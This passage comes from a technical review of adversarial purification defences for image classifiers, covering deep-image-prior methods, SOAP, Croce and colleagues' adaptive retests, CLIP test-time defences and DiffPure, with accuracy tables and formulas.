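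The attack's strength hardly affects the timing either. With the slowest setting, the fit took an average of 243.8 seconds on unattacked images, 244.0 at a budget of 2 and 242.0 at a budget of 16. A rule that responded to the perturbation would presumably stop earlier when the perturbation was larger. These averages give little sign that the rule adapts, though they could conceal differences between individual images.

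With the fastest setting, accuracy was about 13% at every budget, probably because the outputs were too blurred to classify. The slowest setting was much more accurate, but it reached only 66.0% on unattacked images. An attack with a budget of 2 lowered this by less than one point, so nearly all the errors at that budget came from the reconstruction.

Lee and Yang also tested a plain smoothing filter, which takes almost no time. With the best filter size for each budget, accuracy was 57.8%, 48.2% and 38.6%. DIPDefend's best setting was 8 to 14 points better, a real but modest improvement for four minutes of computation per image. Both methods' settings were chosen after the results were known.

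No single setting suited every image. When Lee and Yang counted an image as correct if any of the four settings gave the right label, accuracy was higher than with the slowest setting alone. To save time, their method first guesses the true label by filtering the image with increasingly large kernels and taking the first label that differs from the original, or the original label if it never changes. It then runs DIPDefend from the fastest setting to the slowest and stops as soon as the reconstruction gets the guessed label. This cut the average time by about 40% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.8 points on attacked images and 3.9 points on clean ones.

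Wang and colleagues later proposed a stopping rule for image restoration that tracks the running variance of the outputs, which is how much the most recent ones differ from one another, without measuring their distance to the damaged input. They report that it consistently stops near the best output in several restoration tasks, whereas earlier rules worked only in narrow conditions. However, the HGD experiments had shown that good restoration doesn't guarantee correct classification.

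### Two networks for one image, and one network for fifty

*Unsupervised Adversarial Defense through Tandem Deep Image Priors* (Shi, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used two DIPs in sequence, in the same year as DIPDefend. The first captures the main content of the attacked image, and the second recovers a clean version from the first one's output. The perturbation would therefore have to persist through both fits to remain in the final image. The tandem method also needed fewer steps than a single DIP.

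They compared the method with ComDefend and HGD on ImageNet, using attacks computed on the classifier alone. These are the results for two of the four classifiers they used:

| Classifier and defence | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, none | 86.4% | 10.9% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| with HGD | 81.7% | 61.2% | 80.8% | 0.8% | 15.3% |
| with ComDefend | 63.3% | 61.2% | 63.4% | 34% | 60.7% |
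| with tandem DIPs | 67.2% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 47.2% | 65.2% |
| DenseNet-161, none | 79.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| with HGD | 73.7% | 41.4% | 71.3% | 2.6% | 28.8% |
| with ComDefend | 61% | 50.8% | 52.3% | 23.5% | 50.1% |
| with tandem DIPs | 60.8% | 56% | 59.2% | 24.6% | 52.4% |

Tandem DIPs beat ComDefend under every attack. Under BIM, the margin was 13 points with Inception v3 but only one point with DenseNet-161. Tandem DIPs also lowered clean accuracy by about 19 points on both classifiers.

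The baseline results are hard to reconcile with those in other papers. Jia and colleagues measured 36% accuracy for HGD under BIM and a 22-point loss on clean images. Here HGD loses only five or six points on clean images, but its accuracy under BIM is almost zero. ComDefend lowers clean accuracy by 19 to 23 points in Shi, Fan and colleagues' tests, compared with 9 to 14 in its own paper. The classifiers differ, but the gaps are as large as the improvements these papers report, so a ranking of purifiers from a single comparison isn't very reliable.

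*Incremental Deep Image Prior for Continual Adversarial Defense*, a more recent student project at the University of Toronto, tried to avoid starting from scratch for each image. Huang trained one network on 50 attacked images in turn, penalising changes to its earlier outputs. This method recovered the original label about 60% of the time, roughly as often as using a separate DIPDefend network for each image.

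### Using the classifier's labels

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, argued that DIPDefend's rule looks in the wrong place. A small perturbation may leave no visible mark on the PSNR curve, but it does change the label, so they watched the labels:

1. Fit a DIP to the input x₀ for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or 3,000 on ImageNet, and keep 200 outputs at equal intervals.
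2. Run the victim classifier on each of them and record its label.
3. Find the places where two neighbouring outputs get different labels. Ignore the first 50 steps, and any output whose structural similarity to the input is below 0.7. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.
4. At each remaining label change, mix the two neighbouring outputs in the proportion that gives both labels the most nearly equal scores. The mixture lies approximately on the boundary between the two classes.
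5. Move each boundary image away from the input by half the distance between them.
6. Average the last 15 of the resulting images and classify the average.

If no label change qualifies, the method averages the last 15 outputs without moving them. Step 4 uses a grid search that divides the line between the two outputs into N parts, which limits the error to 1/(2N) of the line's length.

Step 5 does most of the work of removing the perturbation. Let the input be x₀ = x + δ, where x is the clean image, and suppose that a boundary image is x + aδ + r. Here a is the share of the perturbation that has returned and r is everything else that the DIP got wrong. Moving half the distance away from the input gives

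(x + aδ + r) + ½ · [(x + aδ + r) − (x + δ)] = x + (1.5a − 0.5)δ + 1.5r

If a third of the perturbation has returned, the step cancels it exactly. If 60% has returned, 40% remains after the step. If only 10% has returned, the step overcorrects, leaving 35% of the perturbation with its sign reversed. In every case, the step increases the reconstruction error by half. Averaging the 15 images reduces this error where it differs between them, but not where they all lack the same fine detail.

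The step also assumes that the classifier goes from right to wrong as the output approaches the input. Early in a fit, the classifier instead goes from wrong to right, because the output is at first too blurred to classify. Moving away from the input at that boundary leads back towards the wrong label. The similarity threshold and the 50-step delay should exclude most of these cases, but images that need fine detail for a correct classification could still be misclassified.

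### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ding and colleagues compared their method with four others on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-50, and 1,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-101. They ran DIPDefend with its authors' code. All the attacks in this comparison were defence-unaware. The tables show results for attacks with a budget of 8 and for C&W and DDN, which look for small L2 perturbations. The average also includes clean images and budgets of 2 and 4.

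| CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM | Momentum | C&W | DDN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9% | 44.4% | 0% | 2.4% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 28.7% |
| ComDefend | 89.5% | 51.0% | 50.1% | 36.7% | 30.4% | 86.4% | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| Super-resolution | 45.2% | 37.7% | 30.3% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 35.3% | 33.5% | 38.8% |
| NRP | 90.9% | 57.7% | 35.9% | 13.0% | 23.1% | 30.5% | 15.5% | 44.9% |
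| DIPDefend | 83.2% | 58.4% | 73.6% | 67.6% | 51.6% | 71.2% | 76.6% | 71.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | 85.6% | 60.1% | 83.1% | 76.1% | 60.4% | 80.8% | 83.4% | 79.9% |

| ImageNet | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM | Momentum | C&W | DDN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.3% | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 1% | 7.4% |
| ComDefend | 81.1% | 12.7% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 77.8% | 63.1% | 28.4% |
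| Super-resolution | 73.3% | 43.7% | 49.3% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 59.5% |
| NRP | 86.7% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 82.1% | 59.5% | 28.6% |
| DIPDefend | 73.0% | 32.7% | 49.1% | 48.7% | 32.9% | 70.5% | 68.9% | 55.0% |
| Ding and colleagues | 84.5% | 39.4% | 67.8% | 61.2% | 33.7% | 82.7% | 82.8% | 68.7% |

Both DIP methods did far better than ComDefend under PGD, and the lead was larger on ImageNet. But DIPDefend reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 90.3% to 73.0%, while Ding and colleagues' method reduced it by only six points. One likely reason for the smaller loss is that their method uses later outputs, which contain more detail. Its SSIM on these images was 0.93, compared with 0.80 for DIPDefend.

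Similarity to the original is a poor guide to robustness, though. Under PGD at a budget of 8 on ImageNet, ComDefend's outputs had an SSIM of 0.82 and DIPDefend's had 0.71, but the classifier got 2.8% of ComDefend's outputs right and 49.1% of DIPDefend's.

ComDefend had the highest accuracy under C&W on CIFAR-10, 86.4%, which is consistent with its earlier success against attacks that barely cross the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues had predicted that DIPDefend would do badly against such attacks, and on CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 12 points lower under C&W than on clean images. On ImageNet the drop was only 2.5 points, so most of its errors under C&W there would have occurred without an attack.

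The super-resolution defence is the hardest result to reconcile with the case against external priors. Although its network was trained on DIV2K photographs, the defence averaged 59.5% accuracy on ImageNet, ahead of DIPDefend's 55.0%. It also beat Ding and colleagues' method under FGSM and the momentum attack at a budget of 8. On CIFAR-10, however, the classifier got only 45.2% of clean images right with this defence. Dataset shift may explain this, since 32×32 thumbnails look very different from high-resolution photographs, but enlarging such small images could also disturb a classifier for other reasons.

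Both DIP methods involve choices that suit a particular dataset. For ImageNet, Ding and colleagues enlarged the network from three levels and 32 channels to five levels and 64 channels, and ran three times as many steps. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 under PGD, accuracy ranged from 67% to 79% across three network sizes and five step counts. Accuracy was lowest at the larger step counts, so the method reduces the harm of fitting for too long but doesn't eliminate it. The best combination scored 79%, but apparently identical settings had given 83.1% in the main comparison, so differences of a few points may mean little.

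Ding and colleagues' method uses one classifier's labels throughout, so its reconstructions might also have fitted that classifier too closely. To check, they reconstructed attacked CIFAR-10 images using an Inception v3 and classified the results with a ResNet-50. Accuracy was 81%, compared with 76% for DIPDefend.

### What ComDefend's collapse on ImageNet can show

Under PGD at a budget of 8, ComDefend's accuracy fell from 50.1% on CIFAR-10 to 2.8% on ImageNet. According to its paper, ComDefend was trained on CIFAR-10 images, so this drop would be expected from Dai and colleagues' argument.

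But the two tests differed in much more than the source of the images. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, each image has 49 times as many pixels, and the classifier was a different network. The attack was also much more effective on ImageNet, where PGD at a budget of 2 reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, compared with 24.6% on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change.

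DIPDefend uses no training images, so its fall between the same two tests gives a rough idea of how much these other changes matter. It fell by 24.5 points, Ding and colleagues' method by 15.3, and ComDefend by 47.3. Subtracting DIPDefend's fall from ComDefend's would leave about 23 points for dataset shift, but only if the stronger attack and the extra classes affected both defences equally, and there is no reason to assume that they did.

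ComDefend failed mainly by leaving the perturbation in place. Its accuracy under PGD on ImageNet was 42.2% at a budget of 2, 18.4% at 4 and 2.8% at 8. It damaged clean images only moderately, keeping 81.1% accuracy, whereas a corrector that shrinks unfamiliar images towards its training average should do more damage. Dataset shift could still be the cause, for example if the compressor preserved the perturbation as if it were the fine texture of a large photograph. But a purifier that removes too little of the perturbation would fail in the same way on any images, including those it was trained on.

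Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy*, found a similar gap. They used 8,850 ImageNet images that a ResNet-152 had classified correctly, and attacked that network without accounting for the defence. The PGD figures are for budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

| Defence | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0% |
| ComDefend | 94% | 44 / 32 / 7 / 2% |
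| JPEG compression | 86% | 59 / 64 / 50 / 37% |
| WebP compression and resizing | 86% | 65 / 68 / 59 / 51% |
| DIPDefend | 79% | 60 / 69 / 60 / 38% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94% | 66 / 72 / 66 / 65% |

At a perturbation budget of 8, DIPDefend kept 60% accuracy and ComDefend 7%. But WebP compression with resizing did about as well as DIPDefend at 8 and much better at 16, and it lost fewer points on clean images. WebP, like JPEG, doesn't learn from a dataset or fit a network to the image. DIPDefend's lead over ComDefend in this test therefore can't be credited to the deep image prior in particular.

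Some of these accuracy figures also rise with the attack budget, when they should fall. DIPDefend's accuracy was nine points higher at a budget of 4 than at 2, and under BIM it rose from 61% at 2 to 77% at 16. An attacker with a larger budget can still use a smaller perturbation, so a competent attack should never become less effective as the budget grows. These attacks evidently did not search for perturbations that would survive the purifier.

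The differences shrank further when Zhu and colleagues computed the attacks on the ResNet-152 and tested them on a different classifier, VGG-19. Under PGD at a budget of 4, ComDefend and DIPDefend both scored 66%, compared with 62% for no defence. At a budget of 8, DIPDefend led by 65% to 47%. Against transferred FGSM at 8, ComDefend did slightly worse than no defence.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, FADDefend, reserves the DIP for heavily perturbed images. It estimates the noise level from smooth patches of the input. If the noise is below a threshold, it applies light JPEG compression and mirrors the image. Otherwise, it runs a DIP for 400 steps first. FADDefend took an average of 13.6 seconds per image, compared with 31.0 for DIPDefend at about 500 steps. Its high clean accuracy may be because most clean images should skip the DIP. An attacker who knows the method could try to keep the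 estimated noise just below the threshold so that the defence skips the DIP.

A direct test of dataset shift would hold the classifier, the test images and the attack fixed, and change only the images used to train the corrector. Ho and Vasconcelos ran nearly this experiment with DISCO, which still performed well after the change, so external priors don't always fail on new photographs. Ding and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues did not include such a test of ComDefend in their comparisons.

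### Attacks that take the purifier into account

Ding and colleagues also attacked the complete systems on CIFAR-10, with two kinds of attack.

One was BPDA, with the identity as the stand-in for every purifier except the super-resolution defence. That defence's output is larger than its input, so they used downsampling instead. After 15 steps at a budget of 2, only DIPDefend and their own method still performed well, with theirs about three points ahead. At budgets of 4 and 8, their method's lead ranged from about 10 points over DIPDefend to 50 over super-resolution.

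A purifier can keep its output close to its input and still respond to changes in the input very differently from the identity. In the linear account of a DIP, a fit of 100 steps might pass on 99.4% of a coarse pattern but only 9.5% of a fine one, whereas the identity passes on both in full. Suppose the classifier's gradient contains one coarse pattern and ten fine ones in equal amounts, and the attacker has a fixed L2 budget. An attacker who follows the true gradient through the purifier concentrates on the coarse pattern. One who replaces the purifier's derivative with the identity puts ten elevenths of the perturbation's squared length into fine patterns, which the DIP mostly removes, and achieves 56% of the possible effect.

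The mismatch can be worse for Ding and colleagues' own method because of the step away from the input. Its result is 1.5 times a DIP output minus half of the input. If the DIP passes on 9.5% of a fine pattern, and the choice of outputs stays the same, then adding one unit of that pattern to the input changes the result by

1.5 · 0.095 − 0.5 = −0.36

The identity predicts a change of +1, so the attack pushes this pattern in the wrong direction. The same happens whenever the DIP has reproduced less than a third of a pattern. Many patterns will have passed that point in the late outputs that the method usually selects, so it is hard to say how much this weakened the attack. A blur that imitated the DIP's response, combined with the same step away from the input, would have been a more accurate substitute and needed little extra computation.

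Real DIPs trained with Adam are not linear, which adds to the difficulty. Each step of the fit depends on the one before it, and a small change in the input can alter which label changes the method selects. The starting weights and inputs are also random and vary between runs. Averaging over such randomness had exposed ME-Net's weakness, but Ding and colleagues do not describe doing so. A 15-step BPDA attack on this method takes 15,000 updates of the DIP for each CIFAR-10 image. An attack with 100 steps, each averaged over 40 draws, would take four million.

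The other attack, HopSkipJump, doesn't use gradients, so a poor stand-in doesn't weaken it. It starts from an image that the system already misclassifies and moves towards the original, using only the system's labels to locate the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues allowed 200, 1,000 or 2,500 queries per image, and their method kept the highest accuracy each time. Even 2,500 queries is fewer than the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The attack also relies on consistent labels near the boundary, and a system whose purifier has a random starting point may return different labels for the same image. The real system could therefore be much less robust than either attack's results suggest.

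## Independent tests of defences that optimise at test time, 2020–2026

Ding and colleagues used short attacks to test DIP defences, and they were also proposing a DIP defence of their own. Independent researchers have run much stronger attacks on other defences that solve a new optimisation problem for every image. In every case they measured less robustness than the original papers had reported, and sometimes almost none. No comparable test of DIPDefend seems to exist, so these results are only indirect evidence about its robustness.

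### Is a changing defence a harder target?

An ordinary purifier uses the same weights for every image, so an attacker can study it once and reuse the results, whereas a DIP has no fitted weights until an image arrives. This was the main argument for RIDE in 2019. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, writing that a representation which changes with every input leaves attackers no fixed model to exploit. The defence also starts computing only after the attacker has committed to an image.

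But the attacker doesn't need fixed weights, only a fixed procedure. Let P(x, r) be the purified image that the procedure computes from an input x and random numbers r. The attacker looks for

max over allowed δ of the average, over r, of L(f(P(x + δ, r)), y)

The fitted weights are intermediate results inside P, like the activations in an ordinary network, which also change with every input. An attacker who has the code can run P on any candidate image before sending it. If P uses no random numbers, the attacker sees exactly the output the defender will get. Otherwise, the attacker sees a sample of possible outputs and can choose an image that fools the classifier on most of them.

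Recomputing the defence for every input slows the attacker's search and often makes the gradient hard to obtain. An attacker can approximate the gradient, as BPDA does, compute perturbations on a simpler system and transfer them, or query the finished system for its labels without using gradients. Each of these methods has worked against at least one such defence.

### SOAP: purifying with a second task

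Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, train a classifier on two tasks at once. One is the usual labelling of images. The other is self-supervised, meaning that it needs no labels. Their method, SOAP, minimises

L_cls + α · L_aux

where L_cls is the classification loss, L_aux the loss on the second task, and α sets the balance. They tried three second tasks: rebuilding the image from the network's features, recognising how far someone had rotated it, and giving the same scores to two altered copies. The last of these, called label consistency, worked best on CIFAR-10. Its loss is

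L_aux(x) = ‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖²

where f gives the class scores and a₁ and a₂ are alterations such as flipping and cropping.

Shi and colleagues expected a perturbation that disturbs the classification to disturb the second task too. The correct label is unknown at test time, but L_aux doesn't depend on it. SOAP therefore adjusts the incoming image x′ to

minimise L_aux(x′ + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_pfy

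SOAP purifies an image by running PGD in reverse for five steps, lowering the loss instead of raising it. The limit ε_pfy restricts how much the purifier can change the image. SOAP tries a range of limits for each image and keeps the smallest one that gives the lowest loss.

SOAP's purification step raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.2% to 51.4% under a PGD attack at 8/255 that did not account for the defence, and lowered its clean accuracy from 86.4% to 84.1%. With purification, accuracy under FGSM was 51.0%, slightly lower than under PGD, which is odd because FGSM takes one step and this PGD attack took 20. Croce and colleagues point to such reversals in SOAP's results as a warning sign.

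Shi and colleagues also tried an attack that used knowledge of the defence. It maximised

L_cls(x′) − β · L_aux(x′)

With a positive β, this favours misclassified images that already score well on the second task, which should leave the purifier little to correct. But increasing β did not help the attack. SOAP's accuracy rose for two of the second tasks and stayed about the same for rotation. Both terms, however, describe the image before purification, so the attack does not account for how SOAP will change it.

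Croce and colleagues attacked SOAP with 1,000 steps of BPDA. They averaged the classifier's gradients over SOAP's intermediate images to steer the whole purification path towards a wrong label. This reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

Croce and colleagues measured SOAP's running time at 518 times that of the classifier alone, although the paper that introduced SOAP called the extra computation practically negligible per image. SOAP takes five steps for each of eleven limits, on two copies of the image, for a total of 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification.

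### Nine defences on CIFAR-10

SOAP was one of nine defences that Croce and colleagues attacked in the same study. Seven alter the image, and the other two, SODEF and closed-loop control, alter what happens inside the classifier. The perturbation budget was 2/255 for closed-loop control and 8/255 for the rest. The last column gives the same classifier's robust accuracy without the defence.

| Defence | What it computes for each image | Running time | Reported | Retested | Classifier alone |
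|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | The solution of a differential equation acting on the features | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | Corrections to the activations in each layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Hedge defence | An image with a higher loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | An image that raises the classifier's confidence | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
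| SOAP | An image that does better on the second task | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| ATLD+ | An image that a second network rates as cleaner | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier | An image that a trained detector finds less suspicious | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purifier | An image whose altered copies have more similar features | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Score-based purifier | Ten denoised copies of the image | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |

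Four defences lost more than half of their reported accuracy. Croce and colleagues measured the 34.5% for closed-loop control when they reproduced the original test, in which the defence's designers had measured 50%.

Five of the nine defences protected a classifier that was already robust. Four of them weakened it by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and the fifth, the anti-adversary, made no difference. Two of these losses are less certain. The hedge defence changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on two other robust classifiers, and the contrastive purifier may have been handicapped because Croce and colleagues had to cut its batch size from 512 images to 50.

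The other four defences started from classifiers with little or no robustness. Three added only 4 to 6 points. The score-based purifier added almost 34, but ordinary adversarial training adds more without slowing down the classifier.

### Where the extra accuracy had come from

The anti-adversary is the clearest example of a defence that can score well without protecting anything. It changes the image to make the classifier more confident in whatever label it already predicts. Apart from rounding errors, this can't turn a wrong label into a right one. But it flattens the loss almost everywhere, which leaves gradient attacks without a direction to follow and also hinders attacks that rely on the classifier's scores. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted labels, with 10,000 queries per image, and measured 66.6% accuracy under attack both with and without the defence.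 Ding and colleagues' label-only attack on DIP defences stopped at 2,500 queries.

AID-purifier had looked effective because its designers relied mostly on perturbations computed on the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues measured the difference on three datasets (SVHN contains photographs of house numbers):

| System and attack | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | CIFAR-100 at 8/255 | SVHN at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
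| Classifier alone | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| With AID-purifier, unaware attack | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| With AID-purifier, attack on the whole system | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

On the first two datasets, the purifier is harmful but looks useful under the unaware attack. On SVHN, the purifier does seem to help, though a longer attack lowered the 29.1% to 25.0%. Standard adversarial training reaches more than 40% on SVHN.

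Part of the problem for SODEF and the contrastive purifier was that AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it fails to fool a classifier. Running it on a robust classifier and passing the results to a purifier therefore tests the purifier mostly on clean images. SODEF kept 60.9% accuracy in such a test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead passed on the most damaging perturbation found for each image, whether or not it had fooled the original classifier.

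Yoon and colleagues' score-based purifier is closely related to the diffusion purifiers. It adds random noise to the image, then takes ten steps in directions that a trained network estimates will make the image more probable. It repeats this process ten times and averages the classifier's predicted probabilities. Yoon and colleagues had attacked it with BPDA and EOT, using the identity as the stand-in for the purifier. Croce and colleagues noticed that it didn't need a stand-in because every step is differentiable. They computed the gradient through the purifier and averaged it over 200 random draws. This reduced robust accuracy from 69.7% to 33.7% in only ten attack steps, and a longer attack might have reduced it further.

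The choice of stand-in evidently matters a lot, and more for some purifiers than for others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares how several purifiers change clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression return nearly the same image, so the identity function approximates them well. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, and BPDA with the identity function is much less effective against them.

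### Advice for future tests

Croce and colleagues drew up recommendations for anyone evaluating a defence of this kind:

- Transfer perturbations from the classifier alone and from other robust models, including those that failed to fool the model they came from.
- Use attacks that need only scores or labels to check that the defended system is more robust than the classifier alone.
- Run a strong gradient attack on the complete system wherever possible.
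- If the gradient is unusable, try BPDA with several stand-ins, and consider using the intermediate images as well as the final one.
- Average over the defence's random choices, or remove them by fixing the random seed at each attack step.
- Design an attack for the particular defence, and be suspicious if it does worse than a generic one.

Some newer work follows such advice. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests its purifier against an attacker who knows even the random seed and runs up to 200 steps of BPDA.

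Croce and colleagues called their results disappointing but still think that defences which optimise at test time are promising, because they can adjust to an unusual input in a way that a static classifier can't. They also suggest that the extra computation could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to compute even more. It does to some extent, because a 1,000-step attack has to run the defence 1,000 times for each image, while the operator runs it once. But the operator has to run it for every image that arrives, nearly all of them harmless, while an attacker may need only one success. Protecting one image with SOAP takes as long as classifying 518 images without it.

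### What this means for DIP defences

None of the nine defences uses a deep image prior (DIP), and neither do the 14 untested defences listed in the study's appendix. No later study appears to have attacked a DIP defence with the combination of long runs, averaging and purpose-built gradients that worked on the tested defences.

The most similar defence in the appendix is LINAC, from *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022). For each image, it fits a small network that maps pixel positions to colours. LINAC's designers attacked it most successfully by training a separate network to approximate the whole transformation. The attacker uses this network in both the forward and backward passes, so the slow fit doesn't have to be repeated at every step. An attacker could train a similar network to approximate a DIP, which would avoid both the repeated fits and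 the crude identity approximation.

Lin, Nguyen and colleagues report that a plain DIP had 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 90.4% on clean images. They don't say whether AutoAttack took the DIP into account. The DIP's outputs had a PSNR of 32.5 dB relative to the attacked images. If every pixel had been changed by the full 8 levels, the original images would have had a PSNR of 30.1 dB, so the outputs were closer to the attacked images than such originals would be. The fit therefore probably ran long enough to reproduce much of the perturbation, and the low accuracy may reflect late stopping more than a strong attack.

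The retests still indicate that fitting new weights for each image does not in itself make DIPDefend and its successors robust. The published accuracy of DIP defences under adaptive attack is also probably too high, since it was measured using 15-step BPDA, with the identity function standing in for the defence in the backward pass, and attacks with few queries.

These tests don't supply a replacement for DIPDefend's reported accuracy, though. The nine defences kept between 4% and 67% accuracy, depending largely on the classifier behind them. All nine also rely on the classifier itself or on a network trained on a dataset, so an attacker has learned weights to differentiate through. A plain DIP has no such weights. Yoon and colleagues' purifier is perhaps the nearest comparison, because it cleans images without consulting the classifier and protects one that isn't robust on its own. Its 33.7%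 accuracy against a ten-step attack suggests that DIPDefend could lose much of its reported accuracy and still keep some, but this is a guess from a single case.

The missing test should be feasible on a few hundred images, so computing requirements alone do not explain its absence. The attack on SOAP needed about 110,000 forward and backward passes per image, if every step ran the full purifier. Attacking a DIP on CIFAR-10 for 100 steps, with 1,000 updates per fit and a fixed random seed, would take about 100,000 passes. However, the networks differ in size, and DIP fits are harder to run in parallel because each image has its own weights.

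### Six defences for CLIP

The same problem has since appeared with CLIP, a different kind of classifier. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and its description. It can label images from a new dataset without further training by choosing the class description whose list is most similar to the image's. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) warns that adversarial training makes CLIP less expressive and proposes altering the image at test time to counter the attack, but acknowledges that adaptive attacks can circumvent such defences.

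*ATAC* (2025) reports an average lead of nearly 50% over earlier test-time defences for CLIP under PGD, across 13 datasets. Its accuracy is sometimes higher on attacked images than on clean ones, and, as with DISCO, those figures can't be true robust accuracy.

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested six recent defences for CLIP. It found that their reported robustness was substantially overestimated and that they failed under basic adaptive attacks. The study traces these failures to a shared assumption that a chosen measurement of the input should differ between clean and adversarial images. Each defence uses such a measurement to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction.

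In the simplest version, the defence computes a score s(x) and corrects the image only if s(x) is above a threshold τ. Most clean images then skip the correction, which is how such defences can preserve clean accuracy. But a score that separates clean images from ordinary adversarial ones may not separate them from adversarial images designed to evade it. If an attacker finds an image x′ within the perturbation budget that CLIP mislabels and for which s(x′) ≤ τ, the defence will not correct it. Lowering τ would catch more of these images but also alter more clean ones.

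The study's own attack, CLIP-MAD, directly manipulates the assumed difference. It needs little computation because it avoids calculating the full gradient, and it can strengthen existing attacks. Across 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of various test-time defences.

Newer defences still use such scores. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) combines a measure of drift under noise with a measure of how unstable the prediction is, and uses the combined score to decide whether to correct the image. It reports beating the strongest earlier defence by up to 46.5 points. An attacker who can control the score might remove much of that lead. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that the features of adversarial images become severely inconsistent as a filter gradually weakens some of the image's frequencies. DIP defences use a similar effect,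 since a DIP adds the finer frequencies gradually.

### Do DIP stopping rules rest on the same assumption?

DIPDefend treats every image alike, without testing whether it is adversarial, and uses the smoothed PSNR only to determine when to stop. Lee and Yang's timings suggest that the smoothed PSNR barely responds to the perturbation, so an attacker would gain little by manipulating it. The weaker point is the assumption that the network fits the picture before the perturbation, which fails if the attacker uses patterns that the network fits early.

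Ding and colleagues' method is much closer to the CLIP defences. If the predicted label doesn't change in the later part of the fit, the method treats the outputs as already free of the attack and doesn't move them away from the input. If a perturbation takes effect so early that the outputs already have the wrong label when their similarity to the input reaches the method's threshold of 0.7, and they keep that label, the method detects no change and averages 15 misclassified outputs.

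Sutanto and Lee's detector relies entirely on such a measurement, so an attacker would look for a misclassified image that gets similar responses from the classifier before and after reconstruction. Gittings and colleagues generated attacks with DIP, which makes it plausible that such images exist, but nobody seems to have searched for them against either method.

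## Purifiers built on diffusion models, 2022–2026

Some researchers fitted a new network to every image, but the purifiers with the highest published scores relied on larger external priors. Since 2022, most of these purifiers have used diffusion models, which turn noise into images step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best known of them.

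### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that somebody has already trained on clean images, so neither the purifier nor the classifier needs new training. It starts by mixing the attacked image xₐ with Gaussian noise ε:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

The time t* sets the amount of noise. As t* goes from 0 to 1, α falls from 1 to almost 0, and the image goes from unchanged to almost pure noise. The diffusion model then works backwards from t* to 0, removing noise in small steps and adding a little fresh noise at each one. The classifier receives the result.

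In the main CIFAR-10 test, t* was 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90, so the mixture keeps 95% of the image's contrast. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels, more than five times the 8 levels allowed to the attacker.

Rebuilding a picture from that much noise requires detailed information about what pictures look like. A diffusion model gets this from training on a whole dataset at every level of noise, so it can fill in plausible fur or lettering where the noise has hidden the original, whereas a DIP has only the one noisy image to work from. This is probably the main reason the strongest purifiers came to rely on external priors, which let them destroy much more of the input and still return a recognisable picture.

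Nie and colleagues blame the weakness of earlier generative purifiers on their generators: GANs tend to leave out some kinds of image, and energy-based models produce low-quality ones. In one test on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, a classifier decided whether each person wore glasses. Under a BPDA attack with averaging and a budget of 16/255, its accuracy was between 11% and 75% with three GAN-based purifiers, and 91% with DiffPure, Nie and colleagues' own purifier.

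The standard benchmarks also favour external priors. Their test images usually come from the same dataset as the purifier's training images, so dataset shift doesn't lower the score.

### How much noise is enough

Nie and colleagues proved that noise brings clean and attacked images closer together. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean images after adding noise up to time t, and qₜ the distribution of attacked ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, never increases as t grows. They also bounded the cost. With high probability, the purified image x̂ satisfies

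‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(1/α(t*) − 1) + C₂ · ln(1/α(t*))

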